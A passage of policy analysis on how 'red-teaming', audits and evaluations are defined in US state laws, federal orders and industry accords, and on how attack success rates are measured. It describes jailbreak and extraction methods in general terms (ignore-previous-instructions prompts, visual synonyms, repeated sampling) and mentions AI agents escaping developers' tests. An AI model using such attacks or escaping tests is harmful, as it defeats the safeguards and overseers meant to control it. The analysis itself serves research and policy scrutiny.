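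The laws prohibit a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that it had "extensively red-teamed" a model, but had only spent two days typing into a chat window, an attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. The company would answer that AI developers routinely use the word this loosely. The laws protect statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a court might have to decide what "red-teaming" means.

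### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit, in the sense of comparing what an organisation does with a stated standard. An independent third party must check whether the developer has complied with the part of the law that covers frameworks and transparency reports, but does not have to test a model.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, meaning its procedures for making sure staff follow its policies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

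The independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. As with the EU's Code, this leaves doubt about whether a firm that depends on one client is independent.

The rules on the auditor's skill are looser. The auditor must have demonstrated competence for the job, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired one such specialist might qualify.

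The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible if the materials describe how to get weapons advice out of a model, but they slow a thorough review.

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) criticised the audit requirement three days before the General Assembly passed the bill. The technology trade group argued that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models, so companies would be fined for failing to do the impossible. The law's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" does suggest that the field is more mature than it is.

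Illinois requires auditors to check compliance, so the objection is weaker than it would be against a requirement to certify that models are safe, where it would be very strong. An auditor needs no new science to check whether a company published its framework and ran the tests it described. Compliance is harder to judge when the framework is vague. If a company has promised "adequate" testing, the auditor must either decide what is adequate or accept the company's opinion.

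Auditing may also make companies write less down. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warned developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advised them to review the role of legal privilege in audits. Security researchers had long made the same complaint about treating red-teaming as an audit.

### The order of 2 June 2026

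The federal government took a different approach, prompted by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Technical evaluators would call this a capability evaluation. The process does not cover biological weapons, loss of control or bias.

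The agencies also have to set a threshold for hacking ability above which the director of the National Security Agency can designate a model a "covered frontier model". A company may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may help choose which partners get it early. This is meant to let the people who defend banks, hospitals and utilities find and fix flaws before criminals have a comparable tool.

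All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a licensing or pre-approval requirement. A high score therefore makes a model eligible for early government access, which the company may decline, but carries no fixed penalty. The 30 days are a maximum, so access for a single afternoon would also fit the order's wording.

Trump's order lets the government test a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, which could come well before the public release. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the arrangement as a review up to 30 days before public release that closely mirrored Biden's mandatory requirement. Trump's order is more precise than Biden's on the first two of the five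 questions, what is tested and against which threat, because it concerns one kind of capability, but it is much weaker on compulsion.

Keeping a benchmark secret stops developers from training their models on its questions. But outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good, and the order lets officials share results with developers only "as appropriate".

Ferren and Nguyen raised other doubts in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen thought that deciding which models to cover would be the hardest part. He wanted the designation to cover whole AI systems, because a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool once connected to other software and real networks. Officials would miss dangerous models if they defined the category too narrowly, but a very broad definition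 would overwhelm the few people able to do the testing.

Ferren doubted that the head start would be long enough. Finding flaws is often easier than getting a school district or water plant to install the fix, and other models may soon match the hacking abilities of the ones the government has tested. Trump withdrew an earlier draft of the order, which had a 90-day review, over concerns that the delay would hurt US companies competing with China.

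### The August framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline and talks on the next steps had begun. The tests, done before a model's wider release, measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks.

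The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote afterwards that the administration did not publish the framework. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a coalition letter asking Trump to make it public. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how long testers get, whether they test a model with its refusals removed, or what a company agrees to do after a worrying result. Without those details, the public cannot tell whether "the government tested this model" means a month of expert work or a short automated run.

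Companies may also be less free to refuse the "voluntary" tests than the term suggests. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military use, as Ferren notes. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. A company deciding whether to take part knows that the government can harm it in other ways. This makes participation more likely. It also means that the real consequence of a bad result may be one that no published rule describes.

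### The accord of 29 September 2026

That September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord's title does not limit it to future, more powerful technology.

Reuters reported the first deadlines in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

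An audit of internal controls examines the company rather than its models. An auditor might confirm that two managers approve every decision to switch off a safety monitor. That would be useful to know, especially after a year in which AI agents escaped from their developers' tests, but it would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The auditor would need to run or commission model evaluations to find that out.

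The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Hiring early gives the auditors time to learn how a company works, and they don't have to finish an audit before the standards arrive. Until then, however, each auditor could examine different things. Since the commitments are voluntary, a company that received a bad report would face no automatic fine or delay.

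The accord's auditors would not necessarily meet Illinois's requirements either. Illinois lets a developer comply by following federal rules or guidance instead, but only if these require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those required by the state.

### Who counts as an auditor or evaluator

The Illinois law only requires the auditor to examine the company's compliance. "Audit" has so far kept that proper meaning in the law but has begun to lose it elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that the law would enable "independent inspections of AI systems". Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, filed the audit as a "testing requirement". Both descriptions suggest that somebody will examine the models.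 NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) said more accurately that the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards".

The same confusion affects the people who do the work. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (October 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted "mandatory AI audits, conducted by AI evaluators", and that lawmakers were still learning about the job. An evaluator needs to know how to draw out a model's abilities, while an auditor needs to know how to check records, interview staff and spot a missing signature. Some organisations may have both skills, but a good evaluator is not automatically a competent auditor, and most accountants could not test a chatbot's abilities in biology.

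"Third-party evaluator" is the looser of the two terms. The state laws set no rules on an evaluator's skill, pay or access, so a consultant who spent an afternoon with the model could count. A developer's sister company might also count, because California does not bar affiliates from acting as evaluators. Its law defines an "affiliate" as a company under common control with another, but uses the term only to add up revenues.

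*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a New York State Senate bill from May 2026, would add outside verification to the RAISE Act. Its definition of "third party verifier" excludes a developer's affiliates. A bill analysed by the California Assembly defines an "AI auditor" as a person or organisation that conducts a covered audit "on behalf of a third party". The definition doesn't require any particular skill, though the bill would also set up a commission on AI standards and safety.

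*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, uses a third word, "verify". It describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The first part describes SB 53 fairly, but the second overstates the state's powers. The state receives summaries, incident reports and whistleblower complaints, but the law gives it no right to examine a model. An attorney general who sued a company could seek its records through the courts to verify its claims, though this would be slow and expensive.

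The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Its list of affiliations suggests how small that field is. Since working on the report, one writer has moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and people with rare skills naturally change jobs. But if the same few hundred people work for the developers, their evaluators and their regulators, a rule that only bars financial interests will not guarantee an independent opinion.

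So far, "audit" and "evaluator" have not changed meaning in the way "red-teaming" did. AI developers had loosened the meaning of "red-teaming" before governments adopted the term, whereas "audit" came from accounting with a fairly strict meaning. Illinois kept much of that meaning. The risk is that companies and reporters will present a clean compliance audit as proof that a model is safe.

### Disclosure, for and against

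The best argument for disclosure-based rules is that a test written into law can quickly become useless. A law passed in early 2023 might well have required testing whether a chatbot would obey an instruction to ignore its previous instructions, a trick that no longer worked at DEF CON that August. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

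*Trust but Verify* adds that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for it. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later and leaves the initial work to the companies, which have much of the expertise.

The opposing argument is that disclosing a risk does not reduce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient", noting that several companies had recently warned that their models posed greater biological risks, and that several had reported people using their models in cyberattacks.

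Disclosure also produces less evidence than its supporters hope if the reports cannot be compared. The California Legislature found that the public needed "standardized, and objective reporting", but let each company choose its own thresholds and tests. Two developers could both report that their models fell below the threshold for catastrophic biological risk even if one model was far more capable than the other. The state could fix this without prescribing the same test for everyone, by requiring every company to report how long testers worked, what access they had, which version they tested and what result would have counted as failure. New York's new office may have the power to require this.

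On balance, there is a good case for requiring disclosure in a first law, but that case weakens each year that the reports stay vague. California's approach would be easier to defend if it required companies to disclose enough for outsiders to recognise a bad test.

### Ten employees under the state and federal rules

The table applies the five questions to the state laws and to the federal hacking tests.

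| Question | State frameworks | Illinois audit | Federal hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | Frontier models, in whichever version the company chooses | The company's compliance | A model's ability to hack |
| Against which threat? | Three kinds of catastrophe, with no attacker specified | None; the yardstick is the law and the company's framework | Cyberattacks, with no attacker specified in the order |
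| By whom, and with what access? | The company, with outsiders as its framework provides | A paid outside auditor who sees the necessary documents | The government, with whatever access the company grants |
| What counts as failure? | Whatever the company's thresholds define | A material deviation from the law | No failure as such; the government designates models above a threshold |
| What follows from a failure? | Whatever the framework provides | A published report, and possibly a lawsuit | The company may offer early access |

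A company that relied on the two-day test by ten employees would probably fall short in California, where its framework has to describe how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties. But it could quickly fix both faults by writing that a model crosses the threshold if an employee obtains complete instructions for a weapon, and that it will consult outside experts "where appropriate". The two-day test would then be the company's official method, and using it would count as following the framework.

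In New York, the company would have to describe the method in detail. The embarrassment of describing it honestly might do more to improve the test than a $1 million fine.

In Illinois, an auditor would review the company's records the following year. If they showed that ten employees had each spent two days testing the model through a chat window, as the framework promised, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had substantially complied. The auditor would have to recommend improvements if the company had broken the law, but a poor test alone would not require them.

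If the company took part in the federal hacking tests, government testers would run their own benchmark without relying on the ten employees, and they might discover a hacking ability that the employees had missed. If the company declined, nothing in the June order would stop it from releasing the model based on the two-day test.

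## The charge that the terms became compliance labels

A company could have met the White House commitments, Executive Order 14110 or the new state laws with little more than ten employees typing into a chat window for two days. Critics conclude more broadly that "red-teaming" has become a label for reassuring the public and regulators. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues asked whether AI red-teaming was "security theater", a show of protection that makes people feel safer than they are.

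The charge is mainly about red-teaming. "Model evaluation" was always a broad term, so it had no strict meaning to lose.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics often run together three claims:

- **The term is vague.** To show this, a critic needs informed people who disagree about which tests count.
- **Red-teaming takes the place of other safeguards.** The evidence would be a company or government that dropped another protection, or never adopted it, because it already had red-teaming.
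- **Weak tests pass as adequate.** This needs an actual test, some proof that it was weak, and a person in authority who relied on it anyway.

A vague term does little harm if companies test thoroughly anyway. Even a law that clearly required developers to try exactly 500 prompts might protect nobody, because a company could comply with it in an afternoon.

Even the vagueness of a policy is hard to measure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates policies on a five-step scale, from no mention of red-teaming, through "encouraged but not defined", to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. Illinois's law would get the lowest score because it never uses the term "red-teaming", although it binds companies more tightly than the 2023 commitments did. Biden's order is hard to place on the scale because it defined red-teaming at length but didn't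 explain how to do it. A better measure might be to describe several exercises to a group of lawyers and engineers and count how often they agree on which ones comply.

### Six exercises, and none that stopped a release

Feffer and colleagues collected the fullest evidence on how people use the term "red-teaming". They examined six publicly reported exercises, sorted 104 research papers, and read the comments that NIST received about its work under Biden's order.

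In the six exercises, subject experts tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Crowdworkers tested Claude 1, and visitors to DEF CON tested several companies' models. DeepMind used one language model to attack another, called Gopher.

Crowdworkers and DEF CON participants had about 30 to 50 minutes for a testing task, while two exercises, at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted six or seven months before release. This comparison is a little misleading because it sets one person's session against a whole project. Together, the 2,244 people at DEF CON had up to 1,870 hours, about a year's work for one person. But someone with 50 minutes can't spend a week on a promising attack, and some weaknesses take that long to find.

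All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, and Feffer and colleagues report that none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have fixed the problems, judged them minor or ignored them. An outsider would need to know what the testers found and what changed afterwards to tell which. But specific examples of bad behaviour were public in only half the cases, and developers often gave few details of their fixes.

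Still, the structure of evaluation gives reason for suspicion. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because it works for the company that wants to sell the model. Outside evaluators are freer to recommend blocking one but usually have no power to enforce it.

The six exercises are good evidence that the term "red-teaming" is vague. One specifically investigated risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some of what the Bing Chat testers called red-teaming was open-ended experiments to find out what the underlying model could do, which is closer to a capability evaluation.

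The evidence that red-teaming replaced other kinds of testing is weaker. Developers had already tested all the models in other ways, such as by measuring how toxic their answers were or asking people to rate them. Biden's order gives the claim more support, because the only test results it required developers to report were from red-teaming.

The best example of a weak test passing as adequate is probably the White House official's statement that DEF CON, with its many novice testers, fitted the companies' commitment to testing by independent experts. The example is mild, because he did not claim that the event alone fulfilled the commitment. The other five exercises can't show much about compliance, because they all took place before Biden signed the order, so no company ran one to satisfy it.

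### What researchers call red-teaming

For the 104 papers, Feffer and colleagues sorted the risks by whether people agree about them. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or how serious it is, as with hate speech. A "consentive" risk is one that everyone recognises as bad, such as a model revealing private information. They then sorted the papers by method:

| Method | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
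|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write and judge the attacks | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| AI helps to write attacks or judge the answers | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A program keeps altering a prompt until it works | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Researchers attack a specific weak point, such as the training data | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, though Friedler and colleagues thought red-teaming worked best when everyone could agree on what counts as a failure. Focusing on dissentive risks can also lead developers to overcorrect. Feffer and colleagues cite a study of exaggerated safety in which models refused harmless requests, such as how to buy a can of Coke.

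The division is rough, as its inventors admit. They count insecure code as something a model should never produce, but a computer security teacher might want some for a class. They put bomb-making instructions on the dissentive side, partly because people can find them on Wikipedia.

The papers also differed in what they assumed the attacker could do. In some, the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data or had enough computing power to search automatically for strings of characters that defeat a model's refusals. A model might be safe from the first attacker and defenceless against the others, so "we red-teamed it" leaves out the most important fact, which is what kind of attacker the model was tested against.

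The survey probably exaggerates how loosely researchers use the word. Feffer and colleagues write that researchers described all these approaches as red-teaming, but they also searched for papers on "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and included them because the techniques were similar in spirit. Some of the variety in the table therefore comes from the survey's own broad definition.

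Developers rarely responded publicly to these papers. One exception was OpenAI's response to an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company.

### What companies told NIST

In December 2023 NIST asked the public how it should carry out its work under the order, including its guidelines on red-teaming. Several companies opposed the vagueness, which they might have been expected to defend if it mainly served them. Google said people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, and called this confusing and potentially counterproductive. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, asked for consistent definitions and global standards. *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), from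 the policy think tank IAPS, asked NIST to distinguish types of red-teaming because practitioners used the word for many techniques.

A clear definition is useful to a company because it shows when the company has done enough. Companies were less keen on details that would reduce their control. According to Feffer and colleagues, Google wanted guidelines to be "flexible", and wanted external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", without explaining how to judge feasibility. It also argued that developers need not publish many of the weaknesses testers find. Intel wanted to start with technical experts and professional red-teamers, and add other specialists as needed.

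Civil society groups wanted more outsiders involved in testing. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked for red teams that represented a system's expected users, and Mozilla wanted independent testing and tools to help outsiders do it. The two sides agreed that the term needed a definition, but a definition alone would not settle their disagreement about who should do the testing.

### How far the "security theater" charge goes

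Feffer and colleagues make a narrower charge than their paper's title suggests. They argue that presenting red-teaming, as publicly defined, as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". They accept that companies may test effectively in private, and call the existing exercises necessary but perhaps insufficient.

That version of the charge is fair. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, makes a similar distinction. It says that red-teaming and the resulting fixes make a system "safer" in the areas that testers investigated, but not generally "safe". An official who reports this limited finding without naming those areas gives a false assurance.

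The stronger charge, that companies knowingly tested for show, needs evidence that Feffer and colleagues did not have. They relied on public information, and a company that published little could have tested very well or hardly at all. They also found their six cases by searching reports and news stories, so the sample may not be typical.

Companies also have commercial reasons to test properly. Business customers want chatbots that do not make things up, and in 2024 Air Canada was held liable for false information from its customer service chatbot. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the first company to tame its products could capture the market. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice and much weaker for a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, which most customers will never try to use.

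### The complaint that red-teaming is too narrow

Social scientists have a different complaint. They argue that AI red-teaming examines models and neglects the people and organisations around them.

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare red-teaming with content moderation, the removal of abusive posts from social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI companies may repeat this mistake if the people who choose what to test for have similar backgrounds. Testers inside a company may also have signed agreements that stop them from raising concerns in public.

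Red-teaming can harm the people who do it. A red-teamer may have to imagine being a sex trafficker or a racist, plan what that person would ask, and then read the answers. Content moderators with similar exposure have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Gillespie and colleagues add that red-teamers may suffer "moral injury", distress at having acted against their own moral code. They also object to judging an event safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people who need help often don't ask for it.

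Their paper is an essay rather than an empirical study, and they acknowledge that there is little research on how red-teaming affects testers. They mention one recent study, which found that red-teamers, moderators and data labellers face similar psychological problems. The comparison with moderators is plausible, but it does not show how common these problems are among red-teamers.

Interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) support the point about organisations. Some participants described red-teaming as simulating hostile hackers, while those employed by technology companies described more interpretive work, assessing a system's responses. One worked in a team of four whose members each monitored a different set of keywords, so they could easily miss a harm that nobody had listed. Red-teaming also tended to neglect research on how people use the products.

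*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds an accountability gap in AI red-teaming. In cybersecurity, the red team and the organisation it tests have obligations to each other. For instance, the organisation should give good-faith testers legal protection and keep them informed about the disclosure of their findings. AI red teams often have no such arrangement.

Majumdar and colleagues go furthest, calling for red-teaming at seven stages, from a project's inception to its retirement. Suppose a hospital plans to use a chatbot to decide which patients to see first. At inception, the red team would ask whether the hospital needs AI at all. At deployment, it would ask what happens to patients if the service fails, and at retirement, what happens to their records. Attacking the model with prompts would not answer these questions. Majumdar and colleagues add that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative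 exercise" without a process for fixing what testers find.

These are good questions for the hospital, but calling them all "red-teaming" would make the term even vaguer. A company could hold a meeting about a product's purpose, call it inception-stage red-teaming, and never attack the model. Restricting the word to attacks on models would make it clearer, but officials who relied on red-teaming alone would then miss even more of what the social scientists care about. The sensible course is to keep the word narrow and require the other checks under their own names. Singh and colleagues take a similar view. They place red-teaming among impact assessments, audits and incident reports, and warn that it will not by itself protect people's civil rights or jobs.

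### The case for broad wording

One defence of the loose wording is that the science is immature. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that some ambiguity is to be expected, because the practice is still developing and terms borrowed from cybersecurity do not fit AI perfectly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) likewise finds that AI red-teaming has no coherent theoretical foundation. A law that fixed a method too early could force companies to keep using a bad one.

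Broad terms also last longer than particular methods. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats red-teaming as an "umbrella term" for manual, automated and mixed testing. OpenAI first used external red-teamers on a major release in 2022, for the image generator DALL-E 2. Two years later, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, a problem that a 2022 rule about text and images would not have covered.

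Both arguments justify leaving the method open, but not leaving out everything else. Ahmad and colleagues list decisions that any exercise involves, whatever its method: who the testers are, which version they get, what instructions they receive and how they record their findings. They also recommend asking of each area "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" A law could require companies to publish these decisions and answers without prescribing a method.

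A third defence is that agencies were supposed to fill in the details. Lawmakers often write a general duty and leave the specifics to experts, and Biden's order did tell NIST to write guidelines. This can work, as it did in the EU, where the Code of Practice is far more detailed than the AI Act. But NIST's guidelines were due months after companies had to start reporting. Officials who plan to add details later should at least delay the duty until the details exist.

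The strongest defence is that even loose exercises find problems. In every case that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. DALL-E's testers found they could get sexual images by describing them with "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release. Red-teamers also compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about weapons. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model sometimes shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate.

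This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks red-teaming is useless, but few of the critics think that. Red-teaming that has found several problems is worth doing, but a developer who has tested only part of a system still can't say that the whole system is safe.

### Who loosened the terms

AI developers were already using "red-teaming" loosely before the White House announced its first commitments in July 2023, so policymakers are not solely to blame.

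In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published four months earlier, Khlaaf (2023) complained that AI developers had taken the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity and changed its meaning. She thought they were really doing boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers try unusual inputs to find unknown ways for a system to fail. She warned that borrowing a security term without the rigour it implies could give people a false sense of safety.

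OpenAI acknowledged the problem the same month. Its system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks and testing, said that the company used "red teaming" informally for several kinds of adversarial testing. A footnote added that OpenAI was working on clearer terminology to reduce confusion and "especially to avoid false assurances". The company kept the term for simplicity and because it had used it with the outside testers.

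The system card took its definition from a 2020 report on how AI developers could back up their claims, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). Biden's order later used strikingly similar wording:

| | 2020 definition | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| The activity | "A structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" | "A structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" |
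| What testers examine | "A plan, organization, or technical system" | "An AI system" |
| Who does it | "Often" dedicated red teams | "Most often" dedicated red teams |
| How they work | They "seek to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods" | They "adopt adversarial methods" |
| Examples of faults | None | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, risks of misuse |

The resemblance does not prove that the order's drafters copied the report. The hedge about who does the testing was already there in 2020. The order broadened the term by dropping the attacker's mindset and adding "limitations". It also narrowed the term by dropping plans and organisations, a change that Majumdar and colleagues complain about.

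The order's definition was arguably more accurate. OpenAI quoted the 2020 wording about attackers, but the people it recruited to test GPT-4 included specialists in fairness, economics, law and education, and much of what they looked for did not require an attacker. By October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had its own definition, which *STAR* (2024) quotes. It describes a structured process for finding "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats" and does not mention an attacker either.

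Some developers used the term "red teaming" more strictly than the law did. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) includes among Microsoft's lessons that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking", a distinction that the order's definition did not make.

It was therefore mostly developers who loosened the meaning of "red teaming", though drafters made the loose meaning matter more. When OpenAI used the term informally in a system card, readers could see roughly what it meant because the card described the testing. OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022, seven months before release, and gave more than 50 experts early versions of the model with few safeguards. The order adopted the term without any of those details, so a company could comply with far less testing than OpenAI had done voluntarily.

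The influence then ran the other way, from policy to developers. In November 2024, twenty months after OpenAI wrote that it was working on clearer terminology, Ahmad and colleagues still used "red teaming" as an umbrella term and quoted the definition in Biden's order.

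## What a red-team result can and cannot show

The result of a red-teaming exercise often reaches officials as a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that someone judged to have worked. In his order, Biden encouraged this by asking companies for a model's "performance" in red-team testing. But depending on how the testers counted, a rate of 5 per cent could come from a model that almost nobody can misuse or from one that anybody with an hour to spare can misuse.

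*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains what testers have to specify before such a number means anything. The paper is by Microsoft researchers and is mainly about jailbreaking. It doesn't apply its argument to red-teamers who only want examples of bad behaviour, since one example is enough to show a weakness.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues turn the threat model, which security teams usually write in words, into something a statistician can use. Their version consists of success criteria, a distribution of goals, and conditions. For a developer worried that criminals will use its chatbot to write scam emails, these might be as follows:

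- The success criteria are the rule for deciding which replies count as a successful attack. A message that a criminal could send might count, while a general explanation of how scams work might not.
- The distribution of goals is the whole range of scam requests that criminals would make, with common requests weighted more heavily than rare ones.
- The conditions are the attacker's resources, information and limits, such as ordinary chat access and no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

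The developer also has to decide how to count repeated tries. If a request works once in 50 tries, the developer could record a success or a 2 per cent success rate.

Once all this is settled, attackers have a true success rate. For a single try, it is α = P(s = 1), where s is 1 if the reply to a randomly drawn request meets the success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can observe α directly, so testers measure A = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n, where each J is the verdict, 1 or 0, that a person or program gives on one of n sample requests.

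If a judge finds that 12 of 100 sample requests succeeded, the 12 per cent describes only those requests, as scored by that judge. It is only an estimate of how often criminals would succeed. The estimate may be wrong because the sample is small, and a larger sample would help with that. It may also be wrong because criminals would make different requests or because the judge makes mistakes, and sending more requests would not fix either problem.

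### When two rates can be compared

Most claims about safety are comparisons, as when a company says that its new model is safer than the old one or that a fix worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make such a comparison meaningful.

They call one condition conceptual coherence, which means the true quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. The new treatment would look better even if it did nothing, and no test of statistical significance would fix that. The other condition is measurement validity, which means each observed rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for.

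In a well-known jailbreaking paper, they found a comparison much like the faulty trial. The paper reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. But the first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the rival method got a single reply. If a request has probability p of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at only 1 per cent and K at 392, that chance is 98 per cent. The new method may still be better, but the two reported success rates can't show it.

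### One per cent, in two different models

Suppose a red team tries 100 dangerous requests on each of two models. On model A, every request succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while on model B, one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The table shows the share of requests that would succeed at least once, on average.

| Independent tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
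| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 1% |

A company that tried each request once would expect the same attack success rate from both models. But an attacker who keeps retrying can get model A to answer almost any request, while model B answers one request for anyone who makes it and refuses the others every time.

Testers who go through all 100 requests once are certain to find model B's weak point, which the developer can then fix. With model A they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing any failure. If they see one and the developer blocks that request, the model is still as likely to fail on each of the other 99. To tell the models apart, testers have to repeat the same requests and report the results for each request separately.

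Real models fall between A and B, and can move from one towards the other without any change in the single-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, under 49 settings that control how varied the replies are. They collected 49 replies to each request under each setting. The single-try rate stayed at around 20 per cent except at the most extreme settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose as the replies became more varied. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any single try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, and many of those worked at least once in 49 tries.

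In another experiment, they took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one unaltered to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times. At least one try succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The earlier researchers had reported 31 per cent for a single try on that model, and had also tested 17 jailbreaking methods with about 50 tries each. The best method reached 88 per cent on this model, and most stayed below 60 per cent.

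The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that repeated attempts may explain much of what looks like a clever attack, and that two companies could honestly report 31 and 83 per cent for the same model.

### Bad requests and bad judges

Testers who count tries in the same way can still measure the wrong thing. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two. The earlier researchers had reported success rates above 80 per cent for this category and treated this as a failure of OpenAI's models to follow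 OpenAI's rules. More likely, the models were answering reasonable questions.

Comparisons between subjects are doubtful for a related reason. If a company reports 2 per cent for biology and 20 per cent for hate speech, the model may be better protected on biology, or the testers may have written harder biology requests. Nobody has a standard way to make requests equally difficult across subjects. This is a problem for policies that expect a result for each of several areas, as the White House commitments do.

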